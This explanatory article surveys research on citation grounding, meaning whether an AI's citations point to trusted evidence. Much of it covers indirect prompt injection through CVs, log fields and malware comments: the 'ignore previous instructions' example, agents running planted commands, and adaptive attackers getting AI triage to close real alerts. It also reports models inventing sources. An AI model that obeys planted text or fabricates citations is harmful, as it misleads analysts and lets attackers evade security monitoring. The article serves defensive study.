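# Citation grounding: measuring whether AI-generated analyses cite trusted evidence

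## What a citation in an AI-generated analysis is meant to establish

Citation grounding is the share of citations in an AI-generated text that point to trusted evidence. The other citations may point to material that an outsider could have written, to instructions, or to a source that does not exist. The measure applies to any analysis in which a language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment) cites its source material, such as an incident report drawn from security logs or a summary of medical papers. Readers tend to treat these citations as footnotes, which they take as a sign that the author had the source in hand and that it supports the sentence. When a language model writes the citation, its presence doesn't establish either of these things.

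Citation grounding concerns only where a citation points and what kind of material is there. This is narrower than the usage in many papers, which call an answer grounded when a source supports it. Whether a cited passage supports the sentence that cites it is a separate property, called citation support. An analysis could score perfectly on citation grounding even if none of its cited passages supported the sentences that cite them.

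### Origins of the idea

Research on linking generated text to sources is recent. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, searched nine literature databases in February 2025 and found 134 relevant papers: one from 2021, four from 2022, 28 from 2023, 96 from 2024 and five from the first weeks of 2025. Early systems such as WebGPT (2021) and GopherCite (2022) answered questions with references to web pages, and Bing Chat and Perplexity soon did the same commercially. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, argued that results were hard to reproduce when they relied on commercial search engines, closed models and human graders. They built ALCE, the first benchmark to score citations automatically. Its test follows an earlier framework, "attributable to identified sources", under which a statement passes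 if it is true on the basis of the cited passages alone.

Researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. Schreieder and colleagues found that 75% of the papers they reviewed refer to citing, 62% to attributing and 13% to quoting, with some using more than one term. They also counted 300 distinct evaluation metrics, but only two evaluation frameworks used in more than one study.

A second line of work comes from record-keeping in computing. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on tracing what an AI agent did, where an agent is a model that searches, calls tools and takes actions over many steps. The review builds on PROV-DM, a 2013 web standard for describing how a piece of data came about, and on computer-security research from the 1970s into how information flows between trusted and untrusted parts of a system. PROV-DM can express that one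 document derives from another, but not that a document supports a claim. According to the review, attribution research usually takes the source as given, checking whether a passage supports a sentence but not who wrote the passage. Citation grounding attempts to check the source's origin as well.

### How a model comes to write a cited analysis

In the most common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages that match the question and adds the best ones to the model's input before the model writes its answer. Gao and colleagues cut Wikipedia into 100-word passages, retrieved 100 of them per question and put the top few into the input, because the models of 2023 could fit no more than three to five in the basic set-up. Each passage had a heading with a number and a title. The input also included an instruction to cite by number and two worked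 examples, and the model produced sentences that ended in bracketed numbers. Designers have to add the numbering and the instruction because, as Schreieder and colleagues point out, standard RAG does not produce citations by itself.

Of the 126 works in one survey that bring in outside evidence, 58% retrieve sources before writing. In 20%, the user supplies the material directly, as when a security analyst pastes in logs. Another 4% let the model search while it writes. In the remaining 18%, the model answers first, and software then looks for a source to attach to each claim. A citation added this way cannot reflect how the model reached its answer, so *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such citations unfaithful by design.

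Retrieving first removes that obstacle, but it does not make the marker a record of what the model used. The model generates the marker the same way it generates the surrounding prose. At each step it scores every possible next fragment of text, and a citation begins when it selects an opening bracket. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) studied this selection in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They asked it simple factual questions twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant one, and compared the score of the opening bracket with the score of the full stop that would end the sentence. They then copied internal signals from one run into the other to find the parts of the network that shifted the balance between the two scores. The result depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The network's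 state at the answer word was not among the most influential signals, although a link between using a fact and crediting its source should show up there.

van Dort and Heuss conclude that the citation can come from a shortcut running in parallel to the production of the answer. This seems to go a little beyond their evidence. They did not trace how the model produced the answer, so they could not check whether the two processes share parts, and they located the mechanism in one model with one document at a time. The more basic point does not depend on their experiment. Wang and colleagues sort links between a claim and a source by how the link came to be on record, and they rank a generated citation lowest, as a "declared" link: the system's own report about itself. The surrounding software can log that a passage entered the model's input. No log shows whether the passage made any difference,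 and finding that out takes an experiment.

### An example, and the terms it needs

Suppose a security assistant has to report on a suspicious sign-in at a company. It has five evidence items and one instruction from the operator, the party that runs the assistant. An evidence item is one identifiable piece of material that the system received or retrieved, such as a log entry, document, passage, or web page. The finished report contains ten citations.

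| Label | What it is | Where its content comes from | Times cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Sign-in log | The company's server | 3 |
| E2 | Security alert | A sensor on the computer concerned | 2 |
| E3 | Asset inventory record | The company's inventory | 1 |
| E4 | Browser identification string | The remote client, so whoever was signing in | 1 |
| E5 | Ticket comment asking that the event count as an approved test | Unknown | 1 |
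| P | Instruction to give finance computers high priority | The operator | 1 |
| E9 | Nothing: no such item exists | None | 1 |

The report's verdict is "approved test activity", and the citation attached to it is E1.

The third column roughly describes each item's provenance, the record of where it came from, who could write or alter it, and how it reached the system. An item counts as trusted evidence if its origin meets a trust rule set before the analysis is scored. Setting the rule first prevents someone who has already read the verdict from adjusting the rule to suit it.

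A claim is one statement in the analysis that a reader can check on its own. A sentence may contain several claims, and citation markers are not always placed to match them. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long a character in *The Choice* spends in a coma. The answer had five citations on the word "novel" and the title, which the question had already given, but none on "three months", the only information the user wanted.

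Instruction text is any text, whoever wrote it, that tells the system what to do or conclude rather than recording facts about the case. P and E5 are both instruction text, although P is legitimate and comes from the operator. Wang and colleagues use a broader category, "evidence units", which includes prompts and policies as well as documents and tool outputs, because they all have content that can be compared with other content. That category makes sense for recording a run but is too broad for weighing evidence. P may explain why the report is marked urgent, but it establishes nothing about who signed in.

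An indirect prompt injection occurs when an outsider places instructions in material that the system reads as data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. This can work because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and predicts what comes next. E5 may be an attack of this kind, or it may be a careless note from a colleague who really was running a test. We can't tell which from the wording of the comment.

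### Five questions about a citation

Someone who wants to rely on a citation has five increasingly laborious things to check. The first two require only the citation and the item's provenance. The third requires comparing two texts, and the fourth usually requires rerunning the system with altered material. For the fifth, a reviewer needs the whole file, including the items the report never cites.

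*Does the source exist?* A citation is resolved if it matches an item that exists and was available to the system. E9 fails this check. Invented references were common in early versions of ChatGPT that had no search component, and Wallat and colleagues consider them relatively easy to spot. E5 passes because the comment is in the ticket, but this doesn't establish who wrote it.

*Is the source trusted evidence?* E5 fails this test because its author is unknown and it is an instruction. P fails only because it is an instruction. Checking whether a passage supports a sentence does not catch this kind of failure because, as Wallat and colleagues note, a wrong answer can have a correct citation when the cited document contains the false information. The verdict in the sign-in report has a different problem. It cites E1, the server's own log, which is among the best evidence in the file, but the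 log doesn't record whether anyone approved a test, so the claim is unsupported even though its source is trusted.

A citation is meant to establish that the source supports the claim. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites two documents. The first states this fact, but the second is about Berlin's nightlife and includes the city's name without identifying it as the capital. Such failures were common in 2023, when Gao and colleagues found that about half of the answers from their ChatGPT and GPT-4 systems to open-ended "why" and "how" questions lacked full support from the cited passages. Even the first Berlin citation doesn't show that the model used the document, because the model could have produced the same text by answering from its training alone and then attaching a document that agreed.

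A citation may be meant to establish source influence, which is how much the answer changes when someone removes or alters a source. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that a citation can have little connection to this influence. The model they tested correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. They then copied four words of that answer onto the end of an unrelated passage, a plot summary of a Batman television episode, and asked again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the plot summary, although the Ledger passage was still in the input. About one citation in seven moved on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, about one in 11 on a third, and about one in 34 on a set drawn from web pages. The model was small, with seven billion parameters, and the rates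 may differ in larger systems. The method also detects only citations that move, so it can miss others that had just as little to do with the answer.

A document can also influence a statement without supporting it. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the system retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. For the sign-in report, it is more useful to consider support and causal influence separately, because E5 could have produced the verdict without giving a good reason to believe it, while the verdict still cited E1.

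*Does the evidence together justify the conclusion?* Analysis integrity means that the conclusions follow from legitimate evidence, not from planted text or framing. Suppose, as a variation on the example, that the assistant writes "the sign-in used the correct password", cites a line in E1 that records this, and drops the sentence if E1 is removed. That citation passes the first four tests. If the report then concludes that the account's owner signed in, the conclusion is still unsafe, because a thief with a stolen password would leave the same line in the log. The alert in E2 might be the only sign of the theft, and a report could omit E2 without containing a faulty citation.

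## Why the origin of evidence matters

The origin of evidence matters to the integrity of an analysis for two reasons. First, outsiders can write some of the material that a system analyses, and some of them want the analysis to be wrong. Second, readers tend to trust a text with citations and seldom follow them, so they are unlikely to notice the resulting errors.

### Text that attackers leave in the logs

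A security log records what other people did to a system, partly using text they supplied. When a browser requests a page, it also sends a string identifying itself, which the server copies into the log. E4 in the sign-in report is one of these strings. Servers also log the address a visitor asked for and the username someone typed at a login screen. An attacker can write in these fields without an account or access to the logging system, because the server stores the attacker's text when it records the attack.

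Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tested how such text can affect a model that reads the logs. They gave gpt-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, three tasks: label each log entry, summarise it, or recommend a response. For each task, they generated 200 synthetic entries and planted text in one attacker-writable field of each of the 120 entries that recorded attacks. They tried four kinds of planted text against four levels of defence on all three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions.

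Text made to look encoded never worked, and direct commands to the model rarely did. False claims of authority and imitations of the formatting around a log entry worked much better. The table shows the results for each of these on the task where it did the most harm, along with the average across all kinds of text and all tasks.

| Defence | Imitated formatting, summaries | False authority, labels | Average of all conditions |
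|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 68% | 26.6% |
| Fields marked as untrusted data | 75% | 15% | 17.3% |
| Marked fields and a phrase filter | 27% | 22% | 13.2% |
| Marked fields and a fixed output template | 38% | 33% | 11.8% |

With 120 attacks per condition, the larger percentages are uncertain by about seven to nine points either way. The averages understate the threat because half of the conditions involve text that almost never worked. Without those conditions, the attack success rate falls from about 50% with no defences to a little under 24% with the output template. The template also did worse against false authority than marking the fields alone. It restricts what the model can write, but only after the model has read the planted text.

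Pandey and Bhujang counted an attack on a summary as successful if the summary accepted the planted instruction, left out the intrusion, or concluded that the event was harmless when the log showed otherwise. In the condition with 96% success, the explicit label "benign" never appeared. A monitoring program that searches reports for attacks labelled benign would therefore have missed nearly all of these failures, because a summary that omits the intrusion or describes it as something milder has no such label to match. To notice the omission, someone has to go back to the log entry and work out what the summary should have said. The label's absence may reflect a narrow definition of a label, though, since the one summary Pandey and Bhujang print from a successful attack states in a sentence that the entry was classified as benign.

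Citation grounding has a similar limitation because it scores only the citations in a report. In the sign-in example, planted text in E4 could lead the assistant to leave out the security alert, E2, even if the report never cites E4.

Pandey and Bhujang suggest, among other remedies, requiring the model to cite the specific fields behind any "harmless" verdict. That seems useful mainly when the system also records who could write each field. A reviewer or a program could then reject a "harmless" verdict that rests on the attacker's own words. Citing the whole log entry would hide the problem, because the entry comes from the company's server even though one of its fields comes from the attacker.

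### Whether newer models resist it

Results of this kind age quickly. In the same study, for example, Pandey and Bhujang wrote a simple simulator of a model's behaviour, calibrated on earlier research into prompt injection. It predicted that direct commands would succeed 92% of the time against an undefended labelling system, but the real rate was zero. The study's measured results come from one small model and synthetic logs, so they don't show how a stronger model would do.

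In April 2026 Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, compared eight models in a related setting. Each model acted as an agent that investigates faults in a company's cloud systems, with tools for reading logs and running commands. Shah planted commands in 32 pieces of log material and ran each model five times on each, for 160 trials per model. The software intercepted every command before it could do anything. The share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command was the planted one, word for word, varied enormously:

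| Model | Ran the planted command |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% |

A rate measured on one model is therefore a poor guide to any other. When Shah told the agents to report their findings and not to fix anything, Llama still ran the planted command in 30.0% of trials, and no other model exceeded 1.9%. This is somewhat encouraging for systems that only write reports, but Shah counted commands, and an agent that runs none could still write a report distorted by the planted text.

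The 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 also needs some care. The model never ran the planted command, but it ran some other risky command in 19.4% of those trials, compared with none of 50 trials on harmless logs. So the text probably did influence it. (Shah identified risky commands by matching text patterns, without validating the patterns, so these counts are rough.)

*LogJack* also gives a reason to care about origin even where good filters are available. Shah ran the 32 pieces of log material through commercial prompt-injection filters. Microsoft's caught one and Google's caught none, although both detected the same planted texts without the log formatting. If a filter can't reliably detect planted text by its wording, a record of who could have written the field is a better guide.

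The most detailed test of newer models is in Canale (2026), *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*. Canale simulated a 200-person company with infrastructure based on Google's published descriptions of its own systems, injected attacks into it, and had a language model sort the resulting alerts. For each alert, the model received up to 25 of the events behind it, context about the people and machines involved, and a warning to treat every field as untrusted data. It replied with a verdict, a confidence and the identifiers of the events it relied on. If it called an alert benign with a confidence of at least 0.7, the software closed the alert without showing it to an analyst.

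The models made serious mistakes even before anyone planted evidence. Two Google models, the cheap Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and the more expensive Gemini 4, cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about three. But of the 39 attacks that earlier stages of the system had detected, flash-lite closed every alert for 17, and Gemini 4 closed every alert for 12.

Both models passed the easiest check, since every citation resolved to an event in the material they had received. But when the alert concerned a real attack, only 56% (flash-lite) and 68% (Gemini 4) of the cited events belonged to that attack. The others were real but unrelated events from the simulated company's logs. Some may have been fair to cite, for instance as normal activity to compare against, but Canale doesn't break them down. A trust rule that accepts the company's own logs would pass all of them, whether or not they were fair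 to cite.

Canale also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on labelled alerts of the same kinds. After training, 99% of the events it cited belonged to the attack, but it still dismissed between 16% and 27% of the attack alerts, depending on the training method, so citing the right evidence does not guarantee the right conclusion.

To test the effect of planted text, Canale ran the same simulated period with and without fixed instructions in the fields an attacker could write, and compared the verdicts case by case. The instructions rarely changed a verdict. Even when every writable field in the attack's own events contained one, flash-lite closed only one case because of them, and Gemini 4 closed none. Flash-lite also kept open three cases that it would otherwise have closed. About 10% of verdicts flipped for unrelated reasons, so a single changed verdict is weak evidence of an effect.

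Newer models are still vulnerable to planted text. Canale calls fixed strings a weak test, and ran a harder one in which a second model played the attacker, proposed a text, saw only the verdict, and tried again. Flash-lite closed 19 of the 46 cases without any planted text. The attacker got it to close 22% of the other 27 on the first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4 held up better. It closed four of 28 cases without planted text, and the attacker got it to close 17% of the other 24 on the first attempt and no more within four attempts. Most attempts made the model call the case malicious, but an attacker may need only one successful attempt.

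The texts that worked were false but plausible accounts of what was going on, and they contained no instructions. This seems to me the most important result for anyone designing a trust rule, because a search for instruction text would miss them. The models had been warned to treat every field as data, but that warning doesn't rule out a lie in a log field, which is data. The reason to discount the lie is that the person under investigation could have written it, not anything in its wording.

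Records that the attacker can't write give some protection. In a fuller version of Canale's system, fixed rules sent the riskiest alerts to analysts without consulting the model, and several related alerts covered the same attack. The adaptive attacker tried to hide seven attacks in this version and failed each time. Gemini 4 twice closed the alert that the attacker was targeting, but each time another alert that the attacker couldn't influence remained for the same attack. This evidence is limited because it covers only seven attacks in a simulation that one researcher built.

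Real attackers have also started to write text aimed at AI systems. The security company ESET found a comment in a malicious script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used in the early stages of an attack on a target in Ukraine. The comment has no effect when the script runs. It was apparently meant to stop an AI scanner before it reached the malicious code, by presenting it with a kind of request that models are known to decline. ESET, which calls the technique GuardBreaker, doesn't report whether the comment worked or whether the target used an AI scanner at all, so the case is evidence only of intent.

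Unlike the other attacks, GuardBreaker is meant to prevent an analysis rather than produce a wrong one. A refusal contains no citations to score. ESET recommends further checks when a result is missing, which would at least prevent the missing result from being treated as a sign of safety.

### Readers trust citations more than they check them

The available experiments suggest that most people reading an analysis don't follow its citations back to the evidence, which makes planted text more harmful. They also suggest that citations make a text more convincing even when the citations are irrelevant.

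In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recruited 303 people online and had each of them ask a chatbot ten questions of their own choosing. GPT-4 wrote the answers, which the software cut to three sentences. Participants were randomly assigned to see zero, one or five citations, and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. For some participants, the citations were the top web search results for the text of the answer. Others saw links drawn at random from earlier participants' questions.

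People in the experiment trusted answers with citations more than answers without, even when the citations were random. They trusted answers with relevant citations more than answers with random ones, but the experiment detected no difference in trust between one citation and five. Even the relevant citations came from a search run after GPT-4 had answered, so they couldn't show where the answer had come from.

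Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had at least one, or just under 10%. The experiment counted a check whenever someone moved the mouse over a citation number, which displayed the web address, so participants could check a citation without opening the page or comparing it with the answer. More than half of the participants who saw citations never moved the mouse over one.

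In an experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants who checked an answer's citations trusted that answer less. The paper describes this as a decrease in trust, but the experiment doesn't show that checking caused it, because the researchers assigned citations at random and let participants choose whether to check them. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check, as the theory behind the study predicts. When participants checked random citations, they rated the answers 7.55 on average, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. This hints that checking helps by removing the extra trust that random citations add, but the comparison is weak because participants checked so few answers.

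If people don't check because checking is tedious, a better display of the evidence might help. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims and matches them. Unlike ordinary citations, it marks claims in the answer that the papers don't support and lists claims from the papers that the answer left out. Twenty-six researchers each used this interface for one task and an interface with ordinary source citations for another. In both tasks, they questioned a model about some papers and then edited a text the model had written.

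The participating researchers trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they relied on it about as much with either interface and were about as confident in their edited texts. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by edit distance, the number of character changes between the model's text and the participant's final version, adjusted for length. Participants liked the idea of seeing the evidence claim by claim but found the screen cluttered and felt they had too little time.

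The study suggests that making readers more suspicious isn't enough, at least when they are short of time, which is a reason to check the origin of citations by machine before the analysis reaches a reader. I wouldn't read it as proof that better evidence displays are useless. With 26 people, a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed, and edit distance is a crude measure of reliance, since correcting one wrong number takes a few keystrokes and rephrasing a sound paragraph takes hundreds.

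Readers' trust in citations might still be reasonable if systems that cite more were also right more often. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) put 2,100 questions to each of six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026, for 12,600 answers in total. The questions came from that day's reporting by six regional BBC services in six languages, and each had five answer choices. The chatbots could search the web and had instructions to cite what they consulted.

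| Chatbot | Answers with a citation | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.3% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 85.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 96.2% | 90.4% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 86.2% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gemini 3 Pro cited least often and came third in accuracy, while GPT-5 cited almost every time and came fifth. The rank correlation between citation rate and accuracy is 0.31, on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. A correlation of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.54), but six chatbots are too few to rule out a real connection. The comparison is also between chatbots, so it doesn't show whether a single chatbot's answers are more accurate when they include citations.

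These chatbots went wrong mostly because they had the wrong evidence. Suzgun and colleagues had three language models sort all 1,497 errors by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot had failed to find relevant material, and in another 32.7% it had found a source on the right topic that reported different details. Only 3.3% came from misreading the correct source.

They also drew on quite different evidence for the same questions. Grok 4 attributed its answers to BBC articles 28.5% of the time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. Suzgun and colleagues think this depends as much on which companies respect the BBC's restrictions on automated copying as on search quality. Some sources were hard to establish because the Gemini models returned redirect links that hid the page's address, and the researchers' software couldn't resolve them. A reader who follows such a link may still reach a real page,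 but software can't label the page's origin.

Even a trustworthy source can give a figure that doesn't answer the question. One question, written in Hindi, was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC Hindi article it was based on gave 7%. English-language maritime sources give 10–12%, for a different scope and period, and chatbots that found those sources first answered from them. A reader who followed such a citation would find the figure in a real publication and have no reason to suspect that the question was about a different figure.

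## Extracting citations and matching them to evidence

The first stage of measuring citation grounding turns a finished analysis into a table with one row per citation. Each row records the marker, the claims it covers, the item it names, and whether that item exists and was available to the system. Software can do most of this without a language model, so anyone can reproduce the result. But several steps require choices, some of which change the later scores a lot.

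### Finding the markers and the claims

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as research agents in *Cited but Not Verified*. They built a parser to extract citations from the models' reports, which were in Markdown, a plain-text format for headings and links. The parser first makes line endings and spacing uniform and removes blocks of program code, where a bracketed number could look like a citation. It then looks for numbered references, ranges of numbers (1 to 3 becomes three citations), footnote labels, linked words and bare web addresses.

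Citations by author and year are harder to find because names and years also occur in ordinary prose. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) therefore searches only for the surnames and years of the papers that the model was shown. The surname must come before the year, with at most eight characters of punctuation between them, not counting endings such as "et al." This produces few false matches, but it misses looser wording such as "Smith's influential study of 2019". It also can't find invented references on its own, because they aren't among the papers the model was shown. A program that measures citation grounding therefore needs a broader search for anything that looks like a citation.

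A broader search still needs a rule for what counts as a citation. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports on 15,150 responses from ten models, including 3,030 to prompts that didn't ask for references. In these 3,030, the parser counted a citation only if it had at least two of three features: a recognisable author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a permanent identifier or volume and page number. It found none. The models may have cited nothing, or mentioned sources with too few of these features for the parser to count.

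The next step is to split the text into claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had 14 models answer 222 synthetic clinical questions from four medical guidelines and back each claim with a word-for-word quotation. Their software removes the citation markers, records their positions, and splits the remaining text into sentences by fixed rules. A language model then picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim. This filter kept 568 of GPT-5 mini's 574 sentences but only 345 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 792, so it strongly affects any score expressed as a share of claims. The method also counts a sentence with three facts as one claim.

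### Which claims a citation covers

Models often write several sentences and put one citation at the end. Onweller and colleagues built a parser that assigns this citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the passage, reasoning that models commonly use one reference for several related claims. In their main results, Zhang and colleagues assign it only to the nearest claim. They also tried wider windows, which cover more of the preceding claims but stop at the previous citation. With a window of one claim, 49.6% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims had a citation. A wider window can raise that share but not lower it, even though the answers stay the same.

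To see how this affects later scores, suppose that four claims precede one citation and the source supports only the last of them.

| | Citation covers one claim | Citation covers all four |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a citation | 1 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Cited claims that the source supports | 1 of 1 | 1 of 4 |
| All claims that the source supports | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

The analysis has three uncited claims under the narrow rule and three claims with a bad citation under the broad rule. Neither rule is right for every text. The instructions for human annotators in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) are broader than both, since a sentence's citation may be in an earlier paragraph or in a list of sources at the end.

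The choice shouldn't affect citation grounding, which counts citations, not claims, unless the software stores one row for each pair of claim and citation. If an analysis cites a server log after one sentence and an anonymous comment after four, the comment makes up half of the distinct citations but four-fifths of the pairs.

When a sentence ends with several citations, each might apply to only one of the facts in it. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) reports that 14.8% of 600 annotated sentences had more than one citation, and about 80% of those had them grouped at the end. In all 71 grouped cases, the annotators judged that every citation applied to every fact in the sentence. This supports applying each citation to the whole sentence, but it doesn't show how many earlier sentences, if any, a citation covers.

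### Identifiers in a closed evidence set

When the software has a complete list of what the model received, it can check a citation's identifier against the list. Any identifier not on the list is unresolved, even if it exists elsewhere.

Kabra, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *EvidenT*, ran into this problem at Bloomberg, where 55 employees tried an assistant for a month. The assistant answered questions from internal documents and sometimes cited plausible web addresses that weren't among the documents it had retrieved. They then used about 500 questions from the trial to compare EvidenT, a pipeline that checks the evidence before the model writes an answer, with two ways of prompting for citations. The table shows the share of answers with at least one address from outside the retrieved documents.

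| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for citations | 31% | 18% |
| Ask for a citation after every sentence | 54% | 23% |
| EvidenT | 0% | 0% |

Because this measure scores whole answers, an answer with more citations has more chances to fail. That may be why the smaller model did worse when it had to cite after every sentence. For the larger model, the difference between the two prompts is small enough to be due to chance. An answer with no citations can't fail, but missing citations don't explain EvidenT's zeros, because 77% of its answers with the smaller model and 93% with the larger one cited at least one document that experts had marked as sufficient to answer the question.

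EvidenT first has a model copy relevant passages and their addresses. Software then calculates what fraction of the five-word runs in each passage also occur in the cited document. It keeps the whole passage if the fraction is above 0.7, and only the overlapping part if the fraction is lower but above zero. If the fraction is zero, the software looks for the passage in the other retrieved documents and either corrects the address or drops the passage. A second call to the model writes the answer from what remains. That call could still invent an address, and with about 500 answers, the true rate of invented addresses could be as high as 0.6%.

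Repairs like these help readers, but a lookup run after the repair measures how well the whole system cites. Measuring the model alone requires running the lookup before the repair.

The same caution applies to *Auditing Retrieval-Augmented LLM Hypotheses for Longitudinal Cell Painting Morphology* (Park, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Cell Painting is a microscopy method that turns images of stained cells into numerical measurements. Park and colleagues used it on human retinal cells exposed to low-dose radiation at five dose rates over nine weeks, and asked a Gemini model for hypotheses to explain the changes at each of the 45 combinations of week and dose rate. Each prompt contained measurements, records of similar-looking cells from a reference library, and excerpts from papers, all with identifiers. A hypothesis passed if every item it cited was in its prompt and it cited at least one measurement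 and one retrieved item.

All 136 hypotheses passed. However, the software retried up to three times when an output failed its checks, so this result doesn't show how often the model cited a nonexistent item on its first attempt. Park and colleagues also say that the test doesn't show whether a cited item supports the hypothesis. Canale's alert-sorting models always passed the same kind of check, but many of the events they cited were unrelated to the attack.

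### Addresses on the open web

A web address may fail to load for reasons unrelated to the model, so Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, check addresses in two steps. They first request the page and call the address non-resolving if the server returns an error other than 403 (access refused), the connection fails or the request times out. They then look up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They call the address stale if the archive has a copy from any date and hallucinated if it has none.

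Rao and colleagues applied this to existing answers from ten commercial systems, including two research agents. These are six of the ten:

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Hallucinated | Stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
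| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.0% |

Across all ten systems, between 3% and 13% of addresses counted as hallucinated. The systems are now old, so the method matters more than the ranking. Separating stale from hallucinated addresses is useful because the remedies differ. A stale address suggests that the system found the page, perhaps through an outdated search index, and some may have worked when the model cited them.

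An address labelled hallucinated may have been real, because the archive is incomplete and a page that disappeared without being copied looks the same as an invented one. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but this error pushes the rates up. Four OpenAI systems had no stale addresses, which Rao and colleagues read as a sign that these systems invented every address that failed. The same pattern could appear if a system adds a tracking tag to each address, because a search of the archive for the tagged version may miss a copy saved without the tag.

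How a study counts blocked pages can matter even more. Many academic publishers return a 403 error to automated requests. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of doubtful addresses in an automated browser and found that 99.7% of those with a 403 error belonged to working sites, although most showed a paywall or another barrier. Onweller and colleagues count a 403 error as a failed link. In a second test by Rao and colleagues, which used questions written by experts, 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses were non-resolving and another 17.0% returned a 403 error. Counting these as failures would raise the rate to about 26%. It is safer to record blocked pages separately, because the software can't read them and a 403 error isn't evidence that they were invented.

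Giving a model a link checker can remove most broken addresses. When Rao and colleagues let models test their links and replace the bad ones, GPT-5.1's share of confirmed broken addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. Another 19.7% of its addresses remained unclassified, mainly because sites blocked the check or gave ambiguous responses. However, a link checker doesn't test whether the replacement page is relevant to the claim.

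A citation can also fail even if its URL loads. The page may have changed since the system read it, or the system may have produced the URL from its training without ever opening the page. In both cases, the live page doesn't show what the model read. A system can avoid both problems by saving the text of each page it opens, along with the URL and time, so that a later check can compare citations against only the saved pages.

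References with no address can be looked up in bibliographic databases instead. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* compared each reference with three databases and scored how well the details matched. A score of 80 or more in any database counted as a match, and 40,529 of 69,557 references (58%) reached it. The study classified the rest as hallucinated, which again groups invented works with real ones that the databases lack or that the model described badly.

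### Exact quotations

If a citation includes a quotation, software can also check that the quoted words occur in the source. *ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) tested eight models on 100 questions about scientific papers, and the models quoted the passages they relied on. A simple text search would reject many faithful quotations, because text extracted from a PDF contains words hyphenated at line breaks, stray spaces, joined letters and curly quotation marks. *ResearchQA*'s software therefore standardizes these features in both the quotation and the paper before comparing them. If there is still no match, it removes all spaces and tries again.

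Imran and Solanky considered comparing meanings instead, using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers. They rejected this because an invented quotation on the paper's topic would resemble real sentences and pass. A threshold on overlapping words has the same weakness to a lesser degree. A 40-word passage contains 36 runs of five words, and changing one word in the middle breaks five of them. That leaves an overlap of 86%, so EvidenT's filter would keep the passage even if the changed word were a dose or a date.

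In ResearchQA, between 70.0% and 84.5% of quotations passed the check, depending on the model. Some that failed may be paraphrases rather than inventions, and others may be faithful quotations of passages that were garbled when the text was extracted. The second explanation is more likely because some models read the original PDF, while the check used only the extracted text.

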